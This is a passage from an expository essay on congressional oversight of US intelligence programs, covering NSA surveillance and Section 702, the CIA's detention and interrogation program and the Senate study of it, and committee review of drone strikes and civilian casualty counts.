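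The Speech or Debate Clause would have protected Wyden from prosecution if he had described the program on the Senate floor. Instead, at an open hearing on March 12, 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question the day before and later gave him a chance to correct his answer, which he did not take.

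In June, Clapper told an interviewer that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could in public. He then wrote to the committee that the answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had been thinking of a different program. The committee had received information about the telephone program, but nobody on it publicly corrected him. Unlike Lee Hamilton's committee, which could not show that McFarlane was lying in 1985, Wyden knew that Clapper's answer was wrong but could not say so without revealing a secret.

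### What the Snowden leak changed

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a FISA court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' call records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given the newspaper the order and many other secret documents. Officials confirmed the program almost immediately.

The leak gave members outside the intelligence committees a reason to ask questions, but no guarantee of answers. On June 25 Representative Morgan Griffith asked the House committee for FISA court rulings on the NSA's surveillance, including a secret 2011 opinion that had found parts of it unconstitutional. He asked again in July, and by August he had been waiting six weeks, according to a complaint reproduced by emptywheel (2013). On July 24 the House came within 12 votes of defunding the telephone program, though the leaders of both parties opposed the proposal.

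The leak also allowed outsiders to test officials' claims that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt dozens of terrorist plots. The privacy board, which had access to classified material, examined the cases in which the telephone records had supposedly helped. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might well have found him anyway.

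The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The two dissenting members thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and that the records could still be useful as insurance.

Before the leak, people who challenged secret surveillance in court usually failed because they could not prove that it had affected them. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so the published order allowed it to sue. The government argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing Section 215 after members had the chance to read about it. A trial judge accepted this argument in December 2013, but a federal appeals court in New York rejected it in May 2015 in *ACLU v. Clapper*.

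The appeals judges held that the word "relevant" could not cover everyone's records, and that Congress could not have endorsed a reading that many of its members and the public did not know about. They noted that members could read the government's account only under tight restrictions. The government's argument that Congress had endorsed its reading had some basis for the Senate, where any senator could have read the account before voting, but it was much weaker for the House, where the committee had not told members in 2011 that the account existed.

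On June 2, 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Under the new program, phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order based on a specific number or similar identifier to get them. The act also required the government to publish or summarize important FISA court rulings. The NSA later ended the new program after it had received records it had no right to have because of technical problems. The legal authority for the program lapsed in March 2020.

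Snowden's leak also did harm. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that most of the documents he took concerned military and intelligence programs with no bearing on Americans' privacy. Still, the committees had known about the telephone program for years and had renewed its legal basis, and they ended it two years after the public learned of it.

### Section 702 and the lapse of 2026

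Congress wrote Section 702 of FISA in 2008 to replace the warrantless interceptions. Under it, the FISA court approves general rules for up to a year at a time, and the NSA and other agencies then choose the targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which the anoni.net community published in December.

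Because some of these people communicate with Americans, the agencies also collect Americans' messages, which the FBI can search for without a warrant. In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step describes a 2022 opinion in which the FISA court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI has since cut its searches for Americans sharply, to 7,413 in 2025 by its own count. Critics still want a judge to approve these searches.

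Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, and Congress passed short extensions while it argued about a warrant requirement. In late April the House approved a renewal until 2029 with tighter checks on FBI searches, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend the law while he held the post. The House rejected a final short extension by 218 votes to 198 on June 11, and the law lapsed the next day.

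Collection continued after the lapse because the FISA court had approved new rules in March, and a transition clause keeps such approvals in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Before the lapse, the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had urged the administration to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill any gap. They were in effect asking the president to prepare to act on his own authority, as Bush had done in 2001.

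The March ruling remains secret. The court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. Wyden warned colleagues in April that it had found "major compliance problems", but again he could not give the details. Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, asked for publication by mid-May. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff complained in October that the government had also missed a legal deadline of September 13 to publish or summarize the ruling. Unless the government does so, most members of Congress will again vote on a surveillance law without knowing how the court has judged its use.

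Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Warner thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill, while Trump has said he opposes renewal unless it comes with his elections bill. Jay Clayton, who replaced Pulte in July, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies stopped cooperating.

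As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the annual defense bill. The court's approval runs until March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target it wants to monitor under FISA.

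## The CIA detention and interrogation program

The committee leaders who heard about the NSA's surveillance in 2002 and 2003 also heard about a second secret program, in which the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and used violence to make some of them talk. On September 17, 2001, President Bush had authorized the agency to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat to Americans. His order did not mention interrogation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee learned of the new detention power that autumn. It recounts that James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, disavowed torture and promised that the agency would report each person it took into custody.

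In March 2002 the CIA took custody of its first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al Qaeda figure. Two psychologists under contract devised methods for interrogating him. They had worked at an Air Force school that trains troops to withstand capture, but neither had ever interrogated anyone. On August 1 the Justice Department approved ten methods, which the CIA called "enhanced interrogation techniques". They included slamming a prisoner against a wall, keeping him awake for days, and waterboarding, which meant strapping him to a board and pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he felt he was drowning. Interrogators began using the techniques on Abu Zubaydah that month, and at one point he became "completely unresponsive".

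Nearly all the detainees had entered custody before most members of the intelligence committees heard about the techniques.

| Date | The program | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Interrogators use the techniques on Abu Zubaydah | No member has heard of them |
| September 2002 | The CIA opens COBALT, its largest secret prison | The CIA briefs the two leaders of each intelligence committee |
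| Early 2003 | The CIA has taken at least 40 people into custody | New committee leaders receive briefings; Representative Jane Harman writes a letter of concern |
| July 2004 | The CIA's inspector general has criticized the program | The four leaders hear about his report |
| November 2005 | The *Washington Post* reveals the secret prisons; a week later the CIA destroys its interrogation tapes | The Senate rejects an independent commission on detainees |
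| September 2006 | 117 of the 119 known detainees have entered custody | The CIA describes the techniques to both full committees for the first time |

The figures come from the Senate committee's later research. The CIA never compiled an accurate list of its detainees, so it could not have kept Pavitt's promise.

### What the leaders heard in September 2002

On September 4, 2002, the CIA briefed Porter Goss, the House committee's chairman, and Nancy Pelosi, its senior Democrat. It briefed Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, who led the Senate committee, on September 27. The CIA's *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009), a chart it later gave Congress, lists two aides at each meeting. Members therefore had more support than at the surveillance briefings, which they had to attend without aides.

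In 2009, a public dispute arose over what the CIA had said at the first meeting. In the *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009), Pelosi said she had been told about techniques the administration "was considering using in the future", and that its lawyers considered them legal. Her spokesman told Roll Call, in *Pelosi Aide Reportedly Present at CIA Briefing* (2009), that the briefers had said waterboarding "had not yet been used". If they said this, it was false, because interrogators had already waterboarded Abu Zubaydah repeatedly in August 2002.

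Goss accused his former colleagues of amnesia. In an article quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods*, he wrote that he was "slack-jawed" that members claimed not to have understood that the techniques "were to actually be employed". His account contradicts anyone who thought the briefing was purely theoretical. But "were to" refers to the future, so it does not contradict Pelosi on whether the CIA admitted it had already used waterboarding.

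The CIA's chart seems to favor the agency. Its entry for September 4 describes a briefing on "the particular EITs that had been employed" on Abu Zubaydah but, unlike several later entries, does not name waterboarding.

The agency's records were also less reliable than the chart suggests. According to emptywheel (2014), a blog that examined the released documents, someone at the CIA cut a sentence about legality from the description of the briefing two days after it took place. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the counterterrorism center, approved the change with the words "Short and sweet". The CIA never finished its memos on some of the other briefings. The blog also found that the agency completed its memo on a February 2003 meeting only in 2007, after the official who handled its relations with Congress had died.

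Parts of the chart are wrong. It lists Goss as attending a March 2005 briefing as a member of the House committee, six months after he had left Congress to run the CIA. It also lists David Boren, who had retired from the Senate in 1994, at a House hearing in 2009, apparently in place of his son Dan. Graham said the CIA first gave him four dates for his 2002 briefings, then conceded that three were wrong after he checked them against the notebooks in which he logged his days. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, sent the chart to Congress as the best information the agency had and left the committees to judge whether it was accurate.

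No transcript exists that could settle the dispute, which may be less important than it seemed. Pelosi acknowledged in May 2009 that an aide had told her in February 2003 that the CIA was using waterboarding. She did not write to the agency herself, and said Harman's letter had been the appropriate response. In an account reprinted by the Sun Journal, anonymous officials claimed that at least two lawmakers at an early briefing had asked the CIA to push harder, but those officials may have wanted to spread the blame. Graham asked for more information in late 2002, but the CIA did not respond, and its officers noted among themselves that he would leave the committee in January.

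### Harman's letter and the tapes

Harman succeeded Pelosi as the House committee's senior Democrat and attended her first briefing on the techniques on February 5, 2003. The CIA told her and Goss that it had videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation and would destroy them when its inspector general finished an inquiry. Five days later she wrote to Scott Muller, the agency's general counsel. Her office published the exchange in *Harman Releases Declassified Letter to CIA on Potential Destruction of Interrogation Videotape* (2008).

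Harman urged the CIA to keep the tape because it "would be the best proof that the written record is accurate". She also asked whether the president had approved the techniques and whether senior officials had examined them on policy as well as legal grounds. Muller replied that she could fairly assume the executive branch had addressed the policy questions. As emptywheel's *Harman's Letter* points out, he did not mention her advice about the tape.

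His answer on policy was misleading at best. At the White House's direction, the CIA did not brief the secretaries of state and defense on the details of the program until September 2003, seven months later. An internal CIA email from that July recorded a fear that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he found out. CIA records also show no agency briefing of the president on the specific techniques before April 2006, though Bush wrote in his memoir that he had discussed and approved them in 2002. Harman had asked the right question, but she could not ask Powell about it without revealing the program.

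Her counterpart in the Senate, the committee's new chairman Pat Roberts, was less curious. A CIA memo on his briefing, again only the agency's version of the conversation, describes him offering "10 reasons right off" why Congress should not oversee the interrogations, according to emptywheel's *Did the White House Review CIA's Records on Congressional Briefings?*.

The CIA kept the tapes for more than two years after the letter. By October 2005, Senator Carl Levin was proposing an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, warned colleagues on October 31 that the proposal was gaining support and would bring the tapes to light, according to emails quoted by the Senate Intelligence Committee. Another CIA lawyer replied that commissions tend to make "very broad document production demands". On November 2, the *Washington Post* reported that the agency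 was running secret prisons abroad. The Senate rejected Levin's amendment on November 8, and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day.

Rodriguez ordered the tapes destroyed. Representative Peter Hoekstra later said that Rodriguez appeared to have acted against a direction to keep them, according to the ABA Journal's *Rep. Disputes CIA Official's Claim of Implicit Authority to Destroy Tapes*. Rodriguez's lawyer maintained that nobody had expressly forbidden their destruction. The CIA's public explanation was that a leak would have exposed the officers on the tapes to revenge by al Qaeda. That danger may have been real, but the emails show that agency lawyers were also thinking about investigators.

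The destruction of the tapes became public in December 2007. Michael Hayden, CIA director since 2006, said the agency had told the committees' leaders years earlier about the tapes and its plan to destroy them. Hoekstra and Silvestre Reyes, by then the House committee's leaders, answered that "this simply is not true" in a letter that Pelosi's office posted as *Chairman Reyes and Ranking Member Hoekstra Write to CIA Director Hayden* (2007). Harman's letter, still classified at the time, proved that the CIA had told their predecessors about the plan. Their predecessors had evidently not passed this on. But nobody told the Senate committee about the destruction itself until November 2006, a year after it happened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terror interrogation tapes destroyed, CIA acknowledges*.

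### From four leaders to two full committees

Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, tried to investigate the program in 2005. By his account in emptywheel's *Lying to Congress before the Torture Tapes* (2007), he asked in May for more than a hundred documents connected with the inspector general's report, and the CIA refused. In 2006 the CIA also refused the full committee's request for documents.

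The CIA was more open with people who might help it. In October and November 2005, Congress was negotiating Senator John McCain's proposed ban on cruel treatment of detainees. On instructions from Vice President Cheney's office, the CIA briefed several Republican senators from outside the intelligence committee, hoping to influence the negotiations. Most members of the committee still knew nothing about the techniques. Earlier that year, CIA officers had also passed favorable classified information to reporters. "We either get out and sell, or we get hammered", one of them wrote to a colleague, worried that Congress would cut the agency's powers. The political leaders of countries that hosted prisons generally knew about them too. Telling the other members of the two intelligence committees would probably not have been riskier than these disclosures.

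Such limited briefings had little basis in law. Bush's 2001 order was a covert action authorization, and Hayden said in 2009 that the program "began life as a covert action". If it was a covert action, even limited notice should have included the party leaders of both houses, but the chart lists no party leader before October 31, 2005. Secrecy News noted that Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, had told senators that the program was not covert action. If Blair was right, the Gang of Eight rule did not apply at all. The CIA could also have argued that the committees already knew about the detention order, much as it had treated the mining of Nicaragua's harbors as one more step in a program it had already reported. But brutal interrogation was surely a significant change to an order that did not mention it.

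Hayden described the techniques to both full committees on September 6, 2006, the day Bush told the public about the program. Only two Senate committee aides could attend. It was the only briefing the full Senate committee received before Congress voted on the Military Commissions Act, which set new rules for trying detainees.

Justice Department lawyers then used the briefings to argue that Congress approved of the program. In a July 2007 opinion, they relied on the CIA's assurance that no member had privately told Hayden to stop the program or called the techniques inappropriate. But McCain had told the CIA on September 11, 2006, that he considered sleep deprivation and waterboarding torture. Senator Dianne Feinstein had written to Hayden the same month that she could not understand why the agency needed the program. In May 2007, Russ Feingold, Chuck Hagel and Ron Wyden also objected in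 writing. Because the senators could not publish their objections, the CIA could misreport them with little risk of being contradicted.

The wider group of overseers also added a rule to the 2008 intelligence bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual. Both houses passed the bill, but Bush vetoed it on March 8, 2008. By then, foreign governments had grown unwilling to host CIA prisons, and press reports and court rulings had done much to close them. The CIA had last used its "enhanced interrogation techniques" in November 2007.

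### The Senate committee's study

The most thorough oversight of the program grew out of the destruction of the tapes. Early in 2008, the Senate committee's staff began reading the CIA cables that described what the tapes had shown. On March 5, 2009, with Feinstein as chairman, the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review, according to ENEWSPF (2014). A small group of staff spent almost four years reviewing more than six million pages of cables, emails, memos and interview transcripts, but interviewed no CIA officials.

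The committee approved the study on December 13, 2012, by 9 votes to 6. On April 3, 2014, it voted 11 to 3 to send the findings and a summary of about 500 pages for declassification, and it published them that December. The full study has more than 6,700 pages.

The Senate committee's report counted at least 119 detainees and found that the CIA had used the techniques on at least 39 of them. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the standard for detention in Bush's order, including an "intellectually challenged" man whom the CIA held to pressure a relative. In February 2008, Hayden had testified to the committee that the CIA had held "fewer than 100 people" and had used the techniques on fewer than a third of them, as Deborah Tate reported for Voice of America.

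The CIA had defended the program by listing terrorist plots it said the program had stopped and terrorists it said the program had helped catch. The committee checked the agency's 20 most-used examples and rejected all of them. In some cases the success had nothing to do with the detainees. In others the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had provided it before interrogators used the techniques. Seven of the 39 men subjected to the techniques provided no intelligence.

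One of the claims the staff tested concerned the capture of Hambali, a Southeast Asian militant suspected of organizing the 2002 Bali bombings. The CIA said that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, had revealed under interrogation that Majid Khan delivered $50,000 to Hambali's associates. The agency called this "the crucial first link" to Hambali. According to the cables, however, Khan had described the payment before Mohammed did, while in another government's custody. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that intercepted communications, a CIA source and a Thai investigation had led to Hambali. The CIA had repeated the inaccurate version in 18 of 20 documents for policymakers and the Justice Department.

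The study criticized the CIA's statements to Congress just as harshly. On April 12, 2007, Hayden testified to the Senate committee about a confidential report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had interviewed 14 former CIA prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. He said that "numerous false allegations of physical and threatened abuse" undermined the report's credibility. CIA records supported allegations of both physical abuse and threats. Officers had threatened to harm the families of at least three detainees, and told one of them that they would cut his mother's throat. At COBALT, officers had stripped and hooded prisoners and dragged them along a corridor while slapping and punching them.

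Hayden had also received an email in which Rizzo, then the acting general counsel, wrote that the Red Cross account did "not sound that far removed from the reality". The comparison is slightly weaker than the study suggests, because the study's notes date the email to November 2006, three months before the Red Cross finished its report. Rizzo was presumably reacting to an early version. CIA staff had meanwhile prepared comments that called important parts of the final report false, and Hayden may have believed them. He told PBS in 2014 that he had been "straightforward and honest" and had passed on what the agency knew.

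Hayden also testified at the same hearing that the CIA had fully briefed the party leaders of both houses, along with the committees' leaders, in 2002. The chart lists no briefing of a party leader that year. This claim is harder to excuse because Hayden had received a memo listing the briefings the day before he testified, according to emptywheel's *Michael Hayden Lied to SSCI on April 12, 2007* (2010).

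### The replies from the CIA and the minority

The CIA answered the study in June 2013. It admitted that it had run the program badly in the early years and had held too few people responsible, but denied that it had set out to mislead Congress. It said the White House had dictated who in Congress could know about the program, and conceded that it had been "comfortable" with that decision. John Brennan, the director by then, said that detainees who underwent the techniques had provided useful intelligence, and that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it.

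The agency also argued that one detainee's statement can help interrogators question another, even if it repeats a known fact. This is often true in intelligence work, and the study may give too little weight to confirmation. But the argument does not support the claim about Hambali, because the CIA had said that Mohammed's information came first. In 2013 the agency still called its chronology accurate.

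In *Minority Views* (2014), Chambliss, Burr and colleagues attacked the study on behalf of six Republicans, describing their paper as a critique and not a separate investigation. They agreed with Brennan's remark, made before his confirmation, that the study was a "prosecutor's brief" (quoted in MPR News, *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program*, 2014). The committee's Republican staff had stopped taking part in 2009, which left the majority's staff to choose and interpret the evidence.

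The critics' best point was that the Senate Intelligence Committee conducted no interviews. Feinstein explained in her foreword that the Justice Department was investigating the tapes and the treatment of detainees, so CIA employees risked prosecution and the agency would not compel them to talk. The committee instead used interviews by the CIA's inspector general and its oral history program. But the Justice Department closed its investigation in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study and over two years before it published the summary. The committee had time to question at least Hayden and his predecessors. Interviews would have mattered most in deciding whether officials knew that their statements were false, though they could not have changed the dates on the cables about Hambali.

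The program's defenders also complained that critics were judging it with hindsight, since CIA officers in 2002 were expecting another attack. Feinstein acknowledged how frightened the country had been. Fear helps explain why the agency began the interrogations without proper preparation, but not why it was still giving policymakers inaccurate accounts of the results in 2009, after years in which it could have checked them.

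The minority also rejected the finding that the CIA had impeded oversight, pointing to the many briefings the agency had given. The CIA's chart lists 40, but only 18 took place before September 6, 2006. In those 18, the CIA briefed 13 members of Congress, eight of whom sat on the intelligence committees. The first briefing came only after interrogators had used the techniques, although Congress had been in recess for most of August 2002. Some overseers therefore knew about the techniques, and the study's summary is rather lenient toward them. It describes what the CIA kept from Roberts, Goss and Harman in more detail than what they did with the information they had.

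### The search of the committee's computers

The CIA had insisted that the committee's staff read its documents in a building the agency leased, on a computer network it supplied. The two sides agreed that the staff would have their own section of the network, which the CIA would not enter. In 2010 the staff noticed that more than 900 documents had disappeared from it. The CIA had removed them, and it apologized.

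The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review, prepared for Panetta, whose findings matched some of their own most critical conclusions. When the CIA disputed those conclusions in 2013, the staff took a printed portion of the review to a safe in their Senate offices. In January 2014 Brennan told Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, the vice chairman, that CIA personnel had searched the committee's section of the network to learn how the staff had obtained the review.

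Feinstein made the dispute public in a Senate speech on March 11. She said the search might have violated the separation of powers and the Fourth Amendment. She also revealed that the CIA's acting general counsel had reported her staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had earlier been chief lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation program, and his name appears more than 1,600 times in the full study.

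The committee had six million pages to work with and read them on the CIA's computers. Brennan at first dismissed the idea that the CIA had hacked into the computers the committee used. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and that the report against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized to both senators. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side, and in January 2015 a board that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline, partly because the rules for the network had been unclear.

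### The 2015 law and the full study

In January 2009 President Obama ordered the CIA to use only the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual, but a later president could have withdrawn the order. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 for an amendment by McCain and Feinstein to write the limit into law, and Obama signed it that November as part of the annual defense act. The law covers anyone the United States holds in an armed conflict but exempts the FBI and other law enforcement agencies. It requires the government to notify the Red Cross of such prisoners and give it prompt access to them. The Pentagon must review the manual every three years and keep it public, so that a president cannot add a secret list of methods. Congress did not include Obama's ban on long-term detention by the CIA.

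The full study remains classified. Richard Burr, who became the Senate committee's chairman in 2015, asked the executive branch to return its copies, and the Trump administration began doing so in 2017. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2016 that the study belongs to Congress and so falls outside the Freedom of Information Act. In 2024, the same court rejected a journalist's attempt to obtain it directly from the Senate, holding that the Speech or Debate Clause protects it. Obama placed a copy in his presidential papers before he left office, which should keep it from being lost. The public cannot request that copy before 2029, and the government could still withhold it then.

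## Drone strikes, boat strikes and the review of targeted killing

While the Senate Intelligence Committee was investigating the CIA's prisons, its staff also went to the agency's headquarters about once a month to watch recordings of drone strikes. The CIA began its drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004 and also carried them out in Yemen. Its Counterterrorism Center had learned from the anger in Congress over the interrogation program, so it regularly briefed the intelligence committees and had members and staff come to watch the videos, according to a 2015 report carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

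At first, the committees did not review the strikes closely. A former senior CIA official who left in 2009 said the committees had done no oversight of the strikes "to speak of" in his time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012). The CIA told the committees when a strike had taken place, but no staff came to see the recordings. Dianne Feinstein, who became chairman of the Senate committee in 2009, wanted to test the agency's claims about its precision, and the monthly sessions began around January 2010.

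Under this arrangement, the CIA sent the committees the key details shortly after each strike. Each month, aides from both houses met in a secure room to watch recordings of the strikes and review the intelligence behind them. Sometimes they also saw telephone intercepts and the CIA's later assessment of whom it had hit. The Senate staff had held 35 of these meetings by February 2013, according to a statement by Feinstein reproduced in *Feinstein Statement on Intelligence Committee Oversight of Targeted Killings* (Goldsmith, 2013).

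### What the reviewers could check

Staff could compare the CIA's description of a strike with the video, for instance to see whether the missile hit the right building and how many people were nearby. They could also ask why the agency believed the target was a militant, but aerial video seldom shows who someone is. One senior aide told the Los Angeles Times that he was "not an imagery analyst" and could only judge whether the description roughly matched what he saw. Two of the Republican aides had spent most of their careers on the agriculture committee, though some aides had long experience in intelligence.

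The CIA also controlled what evidence aides could see. They saw a sample of the intelligence but none of the agency's internal cables about the strikes and their aftermath, according to a 2015 New York Times article, *Deep Support in Washington for C.I.A.’s Drone Missions*, preserved by News Sniffer. Internal cables had allowed the Senate staff to disprove the CIA's account of Hambali's capture.

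Even a genuine video of a strike could mislead the people reviewing it. On June 4, 2012, a strike in Pakistan killed Abu Yahya al-Libi, al Qaeda's second-in-command. Congressional aides told the Los Angeles Times that the video showed him dying alone, which they thought disproved press reports of 15 deaths. A year later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bureau investigation finds fresh evidence of CIA drone strikes on rescuers* (2013) concluded that at least 16 people, all alleged militants, had died in a series of missile strikes that day, some of which reportedly targeted rescuers. In a companion article, Ross (2013) suggested that the aides may have seen only the last missile. The CIA replied that it gave the committees accurate information. The Bureau relied on local accounts, which can be wrong, but several news organizations had reported similar numbers.

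The committee could have looked for outside evidence without revealing any secrets. The Bureau contacted four organizations that had published field investigations of civilian deaths in Pakistan, and none had heard from the committee's members or staff.

One senior aide told the Los Angeles Times that he did not think the reviewers had ever seen anything inappropriate. Congressional officials believed the reviews had made the CIA more careful, but they struggled to name anything the agency had changed. Representative Adam Schiff, who had watched some of the videos, said the agency took "extraordinary care", but he was not convinced that everyone killed in "signature strikes" was a militant. In those strikes, the CIA attacked armed men because their behavior fit a pattern, often without knowing their names.

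### The killing of Anwar al-Awlaki

On September 30, 2011, a CIA drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric who had joined al Qaeda's branch there. The AP (2013) reported that John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, later linked al-Awlaki to at least three attacks planned or carried out on American soil. No court had tried him. No recording could settle the main question, which was whether a president may order the killing of a US citizen without a trial.

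Justice Department lawyers wrote secret opinions on targeted killing in February and July 2010. That year, the Senate Intelligence Committee began asking for all the department's opinions on the subject. Feinstein sent three letters, each with her Republican vice chairman. In 2012 the committee's annual bill required the department to hand over the opinions, but the final version left that requirement out. emptywheel (2013) counted 14 requests for the opinions by members of Congress.

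The senators gained leverage when Obama nominated Brennan to run the CIA. On February 4, 2013, three days before his hearing, 11 senators asked for the opinions and hinted that a refusal could affect nominations. That night NBC News published a 16-page Justice Department summary of the legal argument. Under its reasoning, the government could lawfully kill a citizen abroad if an "informed, high-level" official judged him to be a senior al Qaeda figure who posed an imminent threat, and if capture was not feasible. PBS's *John Brennan’s CIA Confirmation Hearing Renews Scrutiny of Counterterrorism Policies* (2013) described the pressure this and other leaks put on the administration.

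On the morning of the hearing, more than 16 months after al-Awlaki's death, committee members first read two opinions on killing citizens, but their staff could not. The White House press secretary, Jay Carney, said the leak had raised interest in the subject and "therefore this decision was made" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2013). The Senate Judiciary Committee's leaders received nothing and protested in a letter published by Senator Grassley's office (2013) that the killing of a citizen raised constitutional questions within their jurisdiction.

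In about three years of requests before Brennan's hearing, the committee gained access to only two opinions. It got two more on the day of the hearing. Feinstein's statement put the total at nine, but HuffPost reported her as saying there were 11, seven of which the committee still could not see. On March 5 the White House agreed to provide more of the opinions that concerned Americans (Human Rights First, 2013), and the committee approved Brennan that afternoon. The committee received further material around the vote, when the White House needed its support, but the committees still had not seen all 11 opinions, according to the ACLU's *Intelligence Committees Get Additional Targeted Killing Memos, But Not the Public*.

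The main opinion became public because the New York Times and the ACLU sued for it. In April 2014, a federal appeals court in New York ordered the government to release much of it. The judges reasoned that officials had already disclosed the legal argument through speeches and the leaked summary, which the department had since officially released. The court published the redacted opinion on June 23, 2014. The whole Senate had gained access to it a month earlier because its author, David Barron, needed senators' votes to become a federal judge.

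### Who reviews a military strike

Two weeks after al-Awlaki's death, a military strike in Yemen killed his 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman, who was also an American citizen. Officials later said he had not been the target. The armed services committees had the main responsibility for reviewing this strike, while the intelligence committees were responsible for reviewing the one that killed his father.

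| | CIA strike | Military strike |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | Intelligence | Armed services and appropriations |
| Notice beforehand | The president reports the covert action finding behind the campaign | Not normally |
| Notice afterward | Shortly after each strike, by arrangement with the committees | In writing within 48 hours, by law, for "sensitive military operations" |
| Regular review | Monthly sessions with recordings and intelligence, from about 2010 | Monthly briefings on counterterrorism, with no duty to show recordings |

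Congress created the notice rule for military strikes in December 2013 and added the 48-hour deadline in 2016, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Congress removed an exception for Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria in 2021. The rule gives the defense committees a firmer right to prompt notice than the intelligence committees have for a single CIA strike, but no right to the legal opinion or the evidence for choosing the target.

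If a president moves a campaign between the military and an intelligence agency, a different set of members and staff has to learn about it. The Congressional Research Service notes that closer cooperation between the military and the intelligence agencies has made it harder to decide which rules apply. Some members of the intelligence committees also sit on the defense committees, which narrows the gap in oversight.

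In 2013 Obama wanted to shift most drone strikes from the CIA to the Pentagon. Feinstein objected that the CIA was more patient and did more to avoid killing civilians. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2014 that Congress had restricted money for the transfer in the secret annex to a spending law. Feinstein may have been right about the military, which hit a wedding procession in Yemen in December 2013 and reportedly killed about a dozen people, but her committee was also defending a program it was supposed to review.

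### The dispute over civilian deaths

In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing on the Nomination of John O. Brennan* (2013), Feinstein said civilian deaths from the strikes had "typically been in the single digits" each year. She said her committee had done all it could to verify the figures, which came from the executive branch. She also complained that she could not publish them because officials treated the program as though it did not exist.

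In November 2013 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required the president to report each year how many people drone strikes had killed. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, objected the following April and promised to look for other ways to release information. The senators dropped the requirement.

The administration published its first count on July 1, 2016. It covered 473 strikes from 2009 through 2015 outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and estimated that they killed between 64 and 116 civilians and about 2,400 to 2,600 militants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted between 380 and 801 civilian deaths for the same period. The government acknowledged that independent estimates ran from about 200 to more than 900, but said it had intelligence that outsiders lacked and that militants spread false reports.

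The official casualty count depends heavily on how officials classify people they cannot identify. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as militants unless evidence later cleared them. The administration denied in 2016 that it made this assumption. Outsiders could not test either account against a particular strike, because the official count did not break down deaths by year, country or agency.

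The official range averages about nine to 17 civilian deaths a year, at or above the top of Feinstein's "single digits". The count also included military strikes, so it does not prove her wrong. One of those strikes, a cruise missile attack in Yemen in December 2009, killed 41 civilians, according to a Yemeni parliamentary inquiry.

In January 2015, a CIA strike near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan mistakenly killed two hostages held by al Qaeda, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian. When Obama announced their deaths that April, he said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of them. The case showed how little aerial surveillance can reveal, and congressional staff who later watched recordings of a building could hardly have seen more. Feinstein called for a yearly public count of deaths, a year after her committee had dropped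 the idea.

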